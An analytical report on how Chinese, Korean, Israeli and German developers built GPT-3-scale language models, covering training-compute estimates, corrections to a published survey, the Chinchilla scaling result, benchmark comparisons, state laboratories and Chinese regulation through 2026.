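### WuDao 2.0 and BaGuaLu

WuDao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, but its mixture-of-experts design used only some of them for each token. No paper describes the full model, so outsiders cannot tell how many parameters it used per token or how many tokens it was trained on. If it used 1% of its parameters for each token, it did a tenth of GPT-3's computation per token.

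Better-documented mixture-of-experts models took little compute to train. Ding and Xiao give the same figure, 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, for Alibaba's M6-T, which has one trillion parameters, and M6-10T, which has ten trillion. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) finds that Google's GShard needed about 45 times less processor time than GPT-3.

BaGuaLu, from April 2022, had 14.5 trillion parameters and ran on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer. Ding and Xiao list no training compute or test scores for it. In their table, they write that the system could train a model of up to 174 trillion parameters, twelve times as many, but in their text they write that the team had trained one. A parameter count that can grow twelvefold on the same machine mostly reflects the machine's memory and how well the software uses it, so it is not evidence of a bigger training effort than GPT-3's.

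Some Chinese developers were sceptical of these counts at the time. Wu and colleagues, who built the dense model Yuan 1.0, knew of no mixture-of-experts model that had been tested without fine-tuning, as GPT-3 had been. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) wrote in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* that such models had not yet outperformed dense ones, but Google's GLaM, published the same month, was a counterexample.

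### Errors in published estimates

The survey by Ding and Xiao was the first detailed English-language study of large Chinese models, but several of its compute figures are wrong.

| Model | Figure in the survey (FLOP) | Recalculated (FLOP) | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | 4.6 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Servers counted as chips |
| Yuan 1.0 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 2.65 × 10^23 | Wrong unit conversion and a different counting method |
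| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 4.2 × 10^22 in the table, 3.1 × 10^23 in the text | Unknown | The figure in the text describes another model |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^22 | Unclear |
| PanGu-α | 5.8 × 10^22 | 5.0 × 10^22 | Unclear, but within the margin of error |

The survey lists GLM-130B as trained on 96 A100 chips for two months, but *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a cluster of 96 servers with eight A100s each, or 768 chips. Using 768 chips instead of 96 multiplies the survey-based estimate by eight, to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is close to the result from the formula.

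The survey seems to have copied the digits of the Yuan 1.0 figure without converting the units. Wu and colleagues report 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, which is 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP per petaFLOP/s-day. They compare this total with 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days for GPT-3, but they count eight operations per parameter for each token, because their software repeats part of the calculation to save memory, while Brown and colleagues count six for GPT-3. With six operations, Yuan 1.0 comes to about 3,070 petaFLOP/s-days, some 15% below GPT-3 instead of 12% above it.

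The higher figure for ERNIE 3.0 Titan comes from an example Sun and colleagues give of what it takes to train a model like GPT-3, rather than Titan itself. The example uses 2,048 V100 chips for 28 days to train on 300 billion tokens. Baidu was still training Titan when the paper appeared, so even a token count from that date would not have given the final total.

The survey's largest error is in its compute figure for the smaller ERNIE 3.0 model. *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) gives 10 billion parameters and 375 billion tokens, which implies over 9,000 times as much compute as the survey lists.

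These corrections affect one of the survey's main findings, that some Chinese models matched or surpassed GPT-3 in training compute. Ding and Xiao cite Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan as examples, but Yuan 1.0 used somewhat less compute than GPT-3, and Titan's total is unknown. GLM-130B matched GPT-3, although Ding and Xiao's table lists it at about a seventh of GPT-3's compute. GLM-130B finished training in July 2022, more than two years after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper.

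HyperCLOVA's figures are also easy to misread, because Naver collected more text than it used to train the model. The corpus contained 561.8 billion tokens. According to *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, the 82-billion-parameter model had been trained on 150 billion tokens when Naver ran its main tests, and on 300 billion by the time Naver offered it through its own development tool. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) treats a corpus size of 540 billion as the training total and concludes that Naver had anticipated DeepMind's later findings about the value of more text. But the tested model had been trained on only 1.8 tokens per parameter, almost the same as GPT-3's 1.7.

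### The Chinchilla result

Those findings came from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, which studied how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between parameters and text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase into parameters, so that a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. The large models of 2021 fit this advice. Jurassic-1 Jumbo, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG ranged from 178 to 530 billion parameters, but none was trained on more than about 300 billion tokens.

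Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division in three ways. They trained models of each size for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest error at each level of compute. They also set nine fixed compute budgets and varied the model's size within each. The error was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones saw too little text. Finally, they fitted an equation to the results:

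**error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. For a fixed amount of compute, a developer can increase N only by reducing D, so the best model balances the two terms.

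All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should roughly triple. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually reduce it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all lengths of training, so their models had more error partway through a run than they would have had at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule. Many of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

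The equations predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter as much compute to run.

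DeepMind had only these two full-scale runs to compare. It also changed the method for adjusting parameters and slightly changed the vocabulary, so the extra text may not account for the whole gain. A larger body of training text is also more likely to include test passages, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on tests of plain text prediction. Still, those smaller changes can't easily explain a gain this large and consistent.

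The result is usually summarized as 20 training tokens per parameter. PanGu-α was trained on 0.2 tokens per parameter, Megatron-Turing NLG on 0.5, and Yuan 1.0 on 0.7. By this rule, Huawei could have used PanGu-α's compute better by training a model with about 20 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. A 175-billion-parameter model like GPT-3 would have needed about 3.7 trillion tokens and twelve times the compute GPT-3 used. The extra parameters that made several foreign models larger than GPT-3 in 2021 were therefore a poor use of limited compute.

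Developers quickly changed how they trained models. Zeng, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University cite the Chinchilla paper as their reason for training GLM-130B on as many tokens as they could in the 60 days they had the cluster. They reached 400 billion, or about three per parameter. Using more tokens per parameter also made the supply of text a tighter constraint, especially for languages with less of it. At 20 tokens per parameter, Naver's entire corpus would be enough for a model of about 28 billion parameters, unless Naver repeated text, which DeepMind had not tested.

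Developers have since trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that ratio gives the lowest training error for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model. A developer with many users can save money by training a smaller model for longer. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B has a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, but *UberWeb* (2026) puts its training at 36 trillion tokens and 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more compute than GPT-3's training used.

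### How the models performed in tests

Training compute measures the effort a developer put into a model, but developers can use compute badly. Test results measure ability more directly, but few tests from this period covered models from several countries under the same conditions.

The best direct comparison between an Israeli and an American model comes from AI21 Labs, which built the Israeli one. *Jurassic-1*, by Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, reports results for Jurassic-1 Jumbo and GPT-3, accessed through OpenAI's API, on ten tasks without worked examples. Both models averaged 66.7%. GPT-3 did better on five tasks and Jurassic-1 Jumbo on three, with two ties. Many of the gaps were only a point or two, and small changes in the layout of a question, such as writing "Q:" for "Question:" or adding a blank line, moved the score on one task by 2.2 points. Equal compute had produced roughly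 equal ability, even though Jurassic-1's larger vocabulary fit about 39% more English text into the same number of tokens.

GLM-130B also performed similarly to GPT-3 in English. It scored 0.9 points higher on MMLU, according to Zeng, Liu and colleagues, while Chinchilla had beaten GPT-3 by almost 24 points with less than twice the compute. But half of GLM-130B's training text was Chinese, so an English test understates what its developers achieved with their compute. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, it scored 80.2%, above both GPT-3 and PaLM. Part of that result came from a design that lets the model use the given text in both directions. When the researchers restricted it to one direction, it did about as well as GPT-3, which reads only in one direction.

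GLM-130B beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan by about 24% on seven Chinese-language tests, with half as many parameters. The comparison somewhat favours GLM-130B, because 5% of its training tokens came from labelled tasks with instructions, and Baidu published Titan's results before Titan had finished training.

Wu and colleagues report that Yuan 1.0 far outperformed PanGu-α on two Chinese question-answering tests. But three of the four PanGu-α scores they quote are identical to the ones Zeng and colleagues published for the 13-billion-parameter version. The result therefore shows that Yuan 1.0 beat a model about a nineteenth of its size, but not how it compared with the 207-billion-parameter version.

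Stanford University's HELM tested models from different developers in the same way, and did so more broadly. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) describes seven categories of measurement and 16 core scenarios, each combining a task, a subject area and a language. By 2023, one version covered 37 models, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023). HELM included AI21's Jurassic-1 models from the start and later added German models. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) lists results for Jurassic-1's successors, the J2 models, and for three versions of Luminous, from the German developer Aleph Alpha. HELM is especially useful for Luminous because that model's training compute is unknown.

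HELM ranks models by average win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins across the scenarios. A model's score depends partly on which other models are included, and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. HELM's core scenarios focus on English and its varieties, so they are a poor test of PanGu-α or HyperCLOVA.

Naver tested HyperCLOVA on Korean tasks and compared it mainly with smaller, specialised models. Less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text was Korean, so comparing the two models in Korean would mostly have measured the difference in their training data. A comparison in English would likewise have favoured GPT-3. Translating the tests does not fully solve the problem, because translation can change how hard a question is.

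Even prediction error, which can be measured without test questions, is not comparable between languages. Wu and colleagues list training errors of 1.64 for Yuan 1.0, 1.73 for GPT-3 and 2.49 for PanGu-α, but these are errors per token, and a token covers a different amount of text in each model's vocabulary. Lieber and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring error per byte, which works for two models tested on the same English documents. But a byte of Chinese holds a different amount of meaning from a byte of English, so error per byte cannot show whether Yuan 1.0 was better at Chinese than GPT-3 was at English.

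Ding and Xiao concluded that the top Chinese models were not far behind Western ones, partly by using parameter counts as a rough guide to performance. PanGu-α shows how unreliable that guide was. Their stronger evidence is that an English version of ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. That was a good result for a model with 10 billion parameters, but it is weak evidence of how well the much larger Chinese models worked.

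## How did Chinese developers build their models?

Ding and Xiao's survey is a useful guide to who built China's early models and who paid for them, despite its mistakes about training compute. They studied 26 models released between 2020 and 2022, some of which handle images or sound as well as language. They aimed to include the most significant models by parameter count and training compute. Besides reading the papers and announcements, they interviewed researchers at leading laboratories and followed discussions in the Chinese press and on social media.

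The sample is more mixed than those criteria suggest. ConSERT has only 345 million parameters, and its developers trained it in a few minutes on a single Nvidia chip. NÜWA came from Peking University and Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia. The 26 models were hand-picked, so the share with a given feature is weak evidence of how common that feature was among Chinese developers in general.

### Chips, ethics and access

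Only three of the 26 teams said explicitly that they had trained without Nvidia chips. Two used Huawei's Ascend chips, one to train PanGu-α and the other to train Zidong Taichu, a model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that handles text, images and sound. The third trained BaGuaLu on the Sunway supercomputer.

Sixteen of the other 23 used Nvidia chips, according to Ding and Xiao's table, including the ERNIE 3.0 Titan team, which also used Huawei chips. The table lists no chip maker for the remaining seven. Most of those probably used Nvidia chips too, because Chinese companies that used domestic hardware liked to advertise it. Huawei's researchers, for example, stressed that PanGu-α relied entirely on Chinese hardware and software.

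Ding and Xiao also tested a common Western belief that Chinese developers ignored ethics. Jack Clark, formerly OpenAI's policy director, once said that a paper without any discussion of bias was typical of Chinese research organisations. Ding and Xiao found some discussion of ethics or governance for 12 of the 26 models, mostly about bias, misuse and environmental harm. This disproves the strong version of the belief. However, discussing ethics in a paper doesn't show that a developer changed anything, and Ding and Xiao warn against taking such statements at face value.

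They learned more about actual practice by applying for access in January 2023 to the four systems they considered open to the public. Inspur, which built Yuan 1.0, and the GLM-130B team asked applicants to describe their background and intended use. Baidu's Wenxin platform and the WuDao platform had user agreements but no such screening. Four is probably too low, since the survey's table describes two image and video models as open-source.

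### The state-sponsored laboratories

The Chinese government had traditionally paid for research through grants from a national science foundation. For large models, it also used a newer kind of institution that brings together public money, professors and company engineers. Ding and Xiao identify three such laboratories as important.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in November 2018 with support from the city of Beijing and the science ministry. The city put in 340 million yuan ($53.3 million) in 2018 and 2019, according to VentureBeat's *China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap*. That is more than four times the estimated cost of GPT-3's final training run, but the money had to fund a whole institute. BAAI drew researchers from Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and senior people from companies such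 as Baidu and ByteDance. Many kept their other jobs. Tang Jie, who led the first WuDao project, was both a BAAI vice president and a Tsinghua professor, according to the technology news site Synced (2021). More than 100 scientists worked on WuDao 2.0, according to Feng's *US-China tech war*.

**Peng Cheng Lab** in Shenzhen mainly contributed computing power. The Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set it up in 2018. Its first large computer, Cloud Brain, used Nvidia chips, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*. For its second, Cloud Brain II, the lab worked with Huawei and switched to Ascend chips. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) gives a planned speed of 1,000 petaFLOP per second, which would take roughly 4,000 Ascend 910s. The lab's director, Gao Wen, also had a post at Peking University. In a 2020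 talk, *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, Gao said the lab should provide computing power, data and models to other AI developers, and that the models had to be open-source.

The provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded **Zhejiang Lab** in Hangzhou in September 2017. The university and the company were to recruit its researchers (Dou 2017, *Alibaba, Zhejiang Government and Local University Open Scientific Research Lab*). Yicai Global's *China's Zhejiang Appoints Alibaba Cloud's Founder as Director* reports that the founder of Alibaba's cloud business later became director of the lab, which had a staff of 2,200. Despite its size, the lab contributed to only one model in Ding and Xiao's sample, BaGuaLu.

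It is hard to tell how much these laboratories added to what universities and companies would have done anyway. In ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*, Jeffrey Ding noted that BAAI had taken credit for a large image dataset that researchers at the company Megvii had described in their own paper. The researchers thanked BAAI as one of three funders. Ding suspected that BAAI's contribution was mostly publicity and asked why companies wouldn't simply work with a university.

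By 2021 there was better evidence of BAAI's importance. It provided computing power for WuDao's language model and released WuDaoCorpora, a collection of 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English. But large collaborations were hard to supervise. In April 2022 BAAI admitted wrongdoing over a 200-page literature review with nearly 100 co-authors that contained plagiarism in more than ten sections. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had passed the writing to graduate students and given some of them as little as a week to do it.

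### PanGu-α

Huawei built PanGu-α with partners, though it is usually called Huawei's model. Zeng and colleagues thank Peking University, Peng Cheng Lab and two Huawei research units, and Ding and Xiao also list Recurrent AI, a start-up. Huawei supplied the chips and MindSpore, the software that divided the model among them. The 2,048 chips were probably about half of those in Cloud Brain II, Peng Cheng Lab's computer. *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says Cloud Brain helped both Huawei and Baidu train language models. If so, the first foreign rival to GPT-3 ran on a machine operated by a state laboratory.

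The team had to build its own collection of text because it knew of only three Chinese collections larger than 100 gigabytes. GPT-3's filtered web text alone came to 570 gigabytes. The team started with nearly 80 terabytes of raw material, mostly web pages, and kept 1.1 terabytes. It dropped web pages that were less than 60% Chinese, removed advertising and duplicates, and deleted documents that contained more than three words from a list of 724 "sensitive" ones.

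Halfway through training the largest version, the team moved half the chips to other experiments. After publishing the paper, the partners released the versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters for download.

### ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Baidu designed ERNIE 3.0 Titan and wrote the training software, PaddlePaddle. Baidu trained the model on Nvidia V100s in its own data centres and on Ascend 910s at Peng Cheng Lab. The ERNIE 3.0 Titan paper lists Gao Wen as an author, along with a Wei Zeng of Peng Cheng Lab. The same name, Wei Zeng, is listed first on the PanGu-α paper.

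Sun and colleagues report that using two kinds of chip took considerable work. The Ascends were fast at large, regular calculations but lost time on small layers and on inputs of varying length. Baidu's engineers therefore divided the model differently on each cluster and padded the inputs to fixed lengths. The new division doubled the training speed on the Ascends with only 22% more chips (1,920 instead of 1,568). The original division had wasted much of the hardware's capacity, and a team without Baidu's software engineers might not have found a better one.

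For Titan, Baidu already had four terabytes of Chinese text from its earlier ERNIE model. It took two million paragraphs from this collection and used the earlier model to generate continuations of their opening sentences. Baidu then trained Titan to distinguish these imitations from the originals, so that Titan could discard its own worst output. Outsiders could use the ERNIE models through Wenxin but could not download Titan.

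### Yuan 1.0

Inspur, a large server maker, built Yuan 1.0 without a university or state laboratory, using 2,128 GPUs. Wu and colleagues do not name the GPUs' manufacturer, but it was most likely Nvidia, whose chips Inspur used in its main AI servers. They chose the model's shape to suit the hardware, with fewer, wider layers to reduce the time chips sat idle in the pipeline. The cluster reached 45% of its theoretical top speed.

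Inspur's collection of text was the largest of the four, at five terabytes. Most of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but little of the archive was usable Chinese text. The team started with 866 terabytes from the archive and had 12.2 left after removing page code and text in other languages. Only 4.2 terabytes of that went into the final collection. The team also filtered the text with a list of 9,759 sensitive words, divided into two classes. It removed the whole article if it found a word from the stricter class, and only the paragraph if the word was from the other class.

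Wu and colleagues also showed that the wording of a prompt could lead the model to make sexist claims, and wrote that its use "needs to be regulated". Inspur offered an API to approved applicants. Inspur sells servers, so the model was also an advertisement for the company, as Megatron-Turing NLG was for Nvidia.

### GLM-130B

GLM-130B began at a Tsinghua University meeting in December 2021. Tang Jie led the project, and his group had already worked on WuDao 2.0, which Zeng and colleagues describe as a mixture-of-experts model with 480 experts. The group now wanted a dense model in Chinese and English that anyone could download. Their main obstacle was computing power, because no organisation was willing to sponsor such a large project and let them give the result away.

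In January 2022 they received a few GPUs for tests, and hardware failures and software bugs used up much of the next two months. In March they got short trials on several other systems, including Ascend 910s, the Sunway supercomputer and chips from Hygon, another Chinese maker. To their surprise, they were able to adapt their code to all of these systems. In late April Zhipu AI, a start-up that had grown out of Tang's group, offered 96 servers with Nvidia chips for 60 days. Training began on 6 May.

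This history shows that Chinese chips could run the code of a large model in 2022, but the team did not have several hundred chips of any kind that it could use for two months.

About two-fifths of the text the team collected came from BAAI's WuDaoCorpora, and about half was English text from the Pile, a public collection. Ding and Xiao list BAAI as a developer of the model, but the paper credits only three Tsinghua groups and Zhipu. Tang's two jobs may explain the confusion.

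The team chose 130 billion parameters because a model of that size fits on one server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s. The team then compressed the parameters to four bits each, so the model could run on four high-end gaming graphics cards with almost no loss of accuracy. Being able to run the model on such hardware probably mattered more to a university laboratory outside China than the model's test scores.

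### 2023: ChatGPT, new rules and open weights

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not offer it in China. The absence of OpenAI's API had already caused anxiety there, and Ding and Xiao quote a BAAI expert who warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade". After ChatGPT's release, Baidu, Alibaba and dozens of other companies rushed to build chatbots. Several well-known people founded start-ups, including Wang Xiaochuan, who had run the search engine Sogou and founded Baichuan, and Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who founded 01.AI. High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, set up DeepSeek.

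The government wrote its rules at the same time:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Zhipu AI releases the weights of ChatGLM-6B, a small chatbot model |
| 16 March | Baidu presents ERNIE Bot, at first by invitation only |
| 11 April | The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes draft rules; Alibaba presents its chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen |
| 15 June | Baichuan releases the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters |
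| 13 July | The government publishes the final rules |
| 3 August | Alibaba releases the weights of Qwen-7B |
| 15 August | The rules take effect |
| 31 August | The first approved chatbots open to the public |
| 13 September | Alibaba opens Tongyi Qianwen to the public |
| November | 01.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba release the weights of Yi-34B, DeepSeek LLM and Qwen-72B |

The final July rules require providers to use lawfully obtained training data and to prevent content that the state forbids. Any service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm, which in practice means getting permission before launch. The rules are milder than the draft, which required output to be true and accurate and gave providers three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content. The final version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy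 and drops the deadline. It also exempts research and services that are not offered to the public in China.

The first approvals went to young companies as well as established ones. Baidu and SenseTime opened their chatbots on 31 August, as did Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan, which was less than five months old. Alibaba had to wait another two weeks. It had based its chatbot on models from Damo, its research institute, according to South China Morning Post's *Alibaba donates its quantum lab to local university, shifts focus to AI*.

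By the end of the year, developers commonly released their models' weights, for several reasons. A start-up without customers could attract programmers' attention this way, as Meta had with LLaMA. Alibaba earns money when people run its free models on computers rented from its cloud. Foreign users who would not send their data to a Chinese company could run the models on their own machines. The rules were aimed at public services, so developers could publish weights while their chatbots were waiting for approval.

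### Did regulation hold Chinese firms back?

Censorship and licensing partly explain why Chinese companies lagged behind OpenAI in chatbots. After Baidu presented ERNIE Bot, the public had to wait five and a half months for its general release, though Baidu probably used some of that time to improve the product. Engineers also had to spend time testing chatbots' answers to political questions.

But the rules can't explain why the models themselves were behind. ChatGLM-6B, Baichuan's first model and Qwen-7B were all available for download before the first approvals. The gap had also opened by August 2022, eight months before the draft rules appeared. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that month, when the best-documented Chinese model had only just matched GPT-3's training compute. Developers were already filtering out sensitive words in 2021, and there is no sign that this limited the size of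 their models.

A shortage of chips and money would explain the timing better. Besides PanGu-α, whose training stopped early, Ding and Xiao mention Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter PLUG. Alibaba planned to train it on 128 A100s for 120 days, then cut the run to 35 days. The GLM-130B team spent more than four months looking for a sponsor.

Large Chinese companies had the money and chips for a larger training run, but until ChatGPT appeared they were unwilling to commit thousands of chips to one model for months. Baidu spent about 25 billion yuan ($3.9 billion) on research and development in 2021, while GPT-3's final run cost an estimated $12 million. Alibaba had a large supply of chips in its cloud business. The United States did not restrict sales of the A100 to China until the second half of 2022, after GLM-130B had finished training. Google had been similarly hesitant before GPT-3.

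From 2023, Chinese companies were willing to build large models, but access to chips became a bigger constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

### Where the developers stand in late 2026

Most of the Chinese companies that led model development in 2021 no longer do. Huawei still makes PanGu models, but it matters far more as a chip supplier. Inspur is again known for its servers. Baidu had the best start of any Chinese company in 2023 and then lost ground. Its chief executive argued that closed models would stay ahead, and it did not release the weights of its main ERNIE models until mid-2025. By then, programmers had settled on Qwen and DeepSeek.

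The state laboratories now mostly support other developers. BAAI offers open-source tools and smaller models, which users had downloaded more than 47 million times by June 2024 (Jiang, 2024, *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption*). MERICS reports that Peng Cheng Lab has used Cloud Brain to run R1, a model from the private company DeepSeek, on Chinese chips. The United States has put both laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them.

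The strongest Chinese open-weight models now come from Alibaba and from younger companies, above all DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, both founded in 2023. DeepSeek had an unusual hardware advantage because High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s for trading and research before the American restrictions, thirteen times as many as the GLM-130B team used. DeepSeek also had no investors asking for a quick product, and it published methods that made training cheaper. OpenAI has accused it of training on the output of American models. Alibaba could pay for its models from its cloud and shopping businesses, and it released them in many sizes, which made them easier to build on.

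Baichuan turned to medical applications, and 01.AI stopped training very large models in early 2025. Both new companies had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, but they had neither DeepSeek's stock of chips nor Alibaba's income.

Zhipu is the main exception among the older developers. It kept releasing competitive GLM models and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Moonshot also has roots in the earlier period through its founder, Yang Zhilin, who co-founded Recurrent AI, the start-up that worked on PanGu-α, and helped design the GLM method at Tsinghua. Jiang notes that several other WuDao researchers went on to lead start-ups. The models the state laboratories paid for in 2021 soon fell out of use, but the people who learned to train large models there are still among China's leading developers.

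## How did firms in South Korea, Israel and Germany build theirs?

Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel and Aleph Alpha in Germany each trained a model to compete with GPT-3. Unlike Huawei and Baidu, none of them relied on a state laboratory. Naver was a large, profitable internet company, while the other two were start-ups funded mainly by investors. By late 2026 AI21 had dismissed most of its staff, and Aleph Alpha had agreed to merge into a Canadian company.

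| | HyperCLOVA | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | Luminous (largest version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Naver | AI21 Labs | Aleph Alpha |
| Parameters | 82 billion | 178 billion | 70 billion |
| Training text | Mainly Korean | English | Five European languages |
| Tokens seen in training | 300 billion | 300 billion | about 588 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 3.7 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| Training compute (GPT-3 = 1) | 0.47 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
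| Chips | 1,024 A100s | More than 800, type undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Aleph Alpha's *Luminous Performance Benchmarks* gives the token count missing from the compute table above, 588 billion for Luminous. At six operations per parameter per token, training the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, four-fifths of GPT-3's total.

### South Korea: Naver's HyperCLOVA

Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine, along with blogs, discussion forums, a question-and-answer site and an online shopping service. GPT-3 suited these services poorly because 92.7% of its training text was English. In October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, Naver announced that it had bought a supercomputer from Nvidia. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* describes a machine with 128 linked servers and 1,024 A100 chips.

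Much of the text was already on Naver's own servers. The collection held 561.8 billion tokens, including 273.6 billion from blog posts, 83.3 billion from forum posts and 27.3 billion from the question-and-answer site. These three categories, which match Naver's main services for user writing, made up 68% of the total. News articles and reader comments supplied another fifth. A foreign company building a Korean model would have had to filter web pages, as Huawei's team did for Chinese, and would have found far less text.

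The 82-billion-parameter version of Naver's model took 13.4 days to process 150 billion tokens. That works out to about 62 trillion useful operations per second for each A100 chip, a fifth of its top speed. By comparison, Inspur's cluster reached 45% of its maximum. Naver's software left much of the hardware's capacity unused, but the company owned the machine and could run it for longer.

#### 204 billion parameters or 82 billion?

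Naver announced a model with 204 billion parameters on 25 May 2021, but the largest of the eight models in its September paper has 82 billion. Naver's researchers say they wanted to study sizes between 13 billion and 175 billion, which are cheaper to run and which OpenAI had not analysed. That explains why the paper includes the 82-billion model, but not why it omits the larger one.

A shortage of computing time probably doesn't explain why Naver published no test results for a HyperCLOVA model with 204 billion parameters. At the speed Naver reports, training it on the same 150 billion tokens would have taken about 33 days. More likely, Naver had no finished model of that size. Its researchers presented their work as the first on a non-English model of nearly 100 billion parameters, which would be an odd claim if the company already had a working model more than twice as large. Naver's development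 tool, HyperCLOVA Studio, also offered versions with 39 billion and 82 billion parameters. Without test results for the larger model, 82 billion is the right figure for comparing HyperCLOVA with its rivals.

#### A tokenizer for Korean

Naver kept GPT-3's network design but changed the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3's tokenizer starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample. An English letter is one byte, and common words soon become single tokens. A Korean syllable such as 한 is three bytes, and a vocabulary built mainly from English text has few entries for Korean, so one syllable can take up as many as three tokens. Korean text therefore needs more computation to process and fills the model's limited input sooner.

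Korean grammar also makes text harder to split into tokens, because particles attach to nouns and endings attach to verbs without a space. The word 학교에서 ("at school") joins 학교 ("school") and 에서 ("at"), and a tokenizer guided only by frequency may cut it in the wrong place. Naver first ran its text through a program that finds these boundaries, then built the vocabulary by merging bytes within the resulting pieces. The model could then recognise "school" whatever particle followed it. Naver's researchers found that the choice of tokenizer made an important difference to test results.

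#### What HyperCLOVA could do

Naver tested each model size by putting solved examples in the prompt, up to 70 for some tasks. It compared the scores with those of much smaller models that other researchers had fine-tuned on thousands of examples per task.

| Task in Korean | 13 billion parameters | 82 billion parameters | Fine-tuned smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (accuracy) | 87.9 | 88.2 | 89.7 |
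| Answering questions about a passage (F1) | 82.1 | 84.9 | 86.7 |
| Sorting news by topic (F1) | 67.9 | 72.7 | 82.6 |
| Judging whether sentences are similar (F1) | 60.0 | 65.1 | 75.9 |
| Translating English into Korean (BLEU) | 27.8 | 31.8 | 40.4 |
| Translating Korean into English (BLEU) | 7.9 | 10.4 | 40.3 |

F1 combines how complete and how precise the answers are, and BLEU measures overlap with a human translation. Both run from 0 to 100.

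The paper claims state-of-the-art results only for learning from examples in the prompt, where the model had little competition because few other Korean models were large enough to learn this way. The fine-tuned models did better on all six tasks. Still, coming within two points of a specialised model on film reviews and passages, without training for either task, was an achievement. The extra parameters added about five points on news topics and almost nothing on film reviews.

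Concentrating on Korean left Naver with a model that translated poorly into English. Its researchers suspected that the training data held too little English, and English and Japanese Wikipedia together supplied less than 1% of the tokens. A company that wanted to sell the model abroad could not have accepted this result, but Naver's customers were mostly in South Korea.

Naver got better scores with p-tuning. Engineers leave the large model unchanged and train a small additional network to produce an artificial prompt made of numbers instead of words. With p-tuning, the 39-billion-parameter version scored 93.0% on film reviews, while the best fine-tuned model scored 91.1%. A 13-billion-parameter version scored 90.7% with only 4,000 training examples, compared with 150,000 for the fine-tuned model.

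P-tuning trains a small prompt network by tracing errors back through the whole model to its input, which OpenAI's API did not allow. Because Naver owned its model, it could run one copy for many services and give each its own prompt network. In one internal test, the 39-billion-parameter version rewrote follow-up questions to a smart speaker so that a simpler system could answer them. P-tuning raised the model's BLEU score on this task from 47.7 to 73.8.

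Naver's researchers described three internal applications of HyperCLOVA, including writing titles for sales promotions, and judged the results comparable to human experts' work. HyperCLOVA Studio let employees who could not program try out such uses by writing prompts. Naver had revenue of about 6.8 trillion won ($6 billion) in 2021. It could use the model in search and shopping and sell access through its cloud business, so the model did not have to pay for itself as a separate product.

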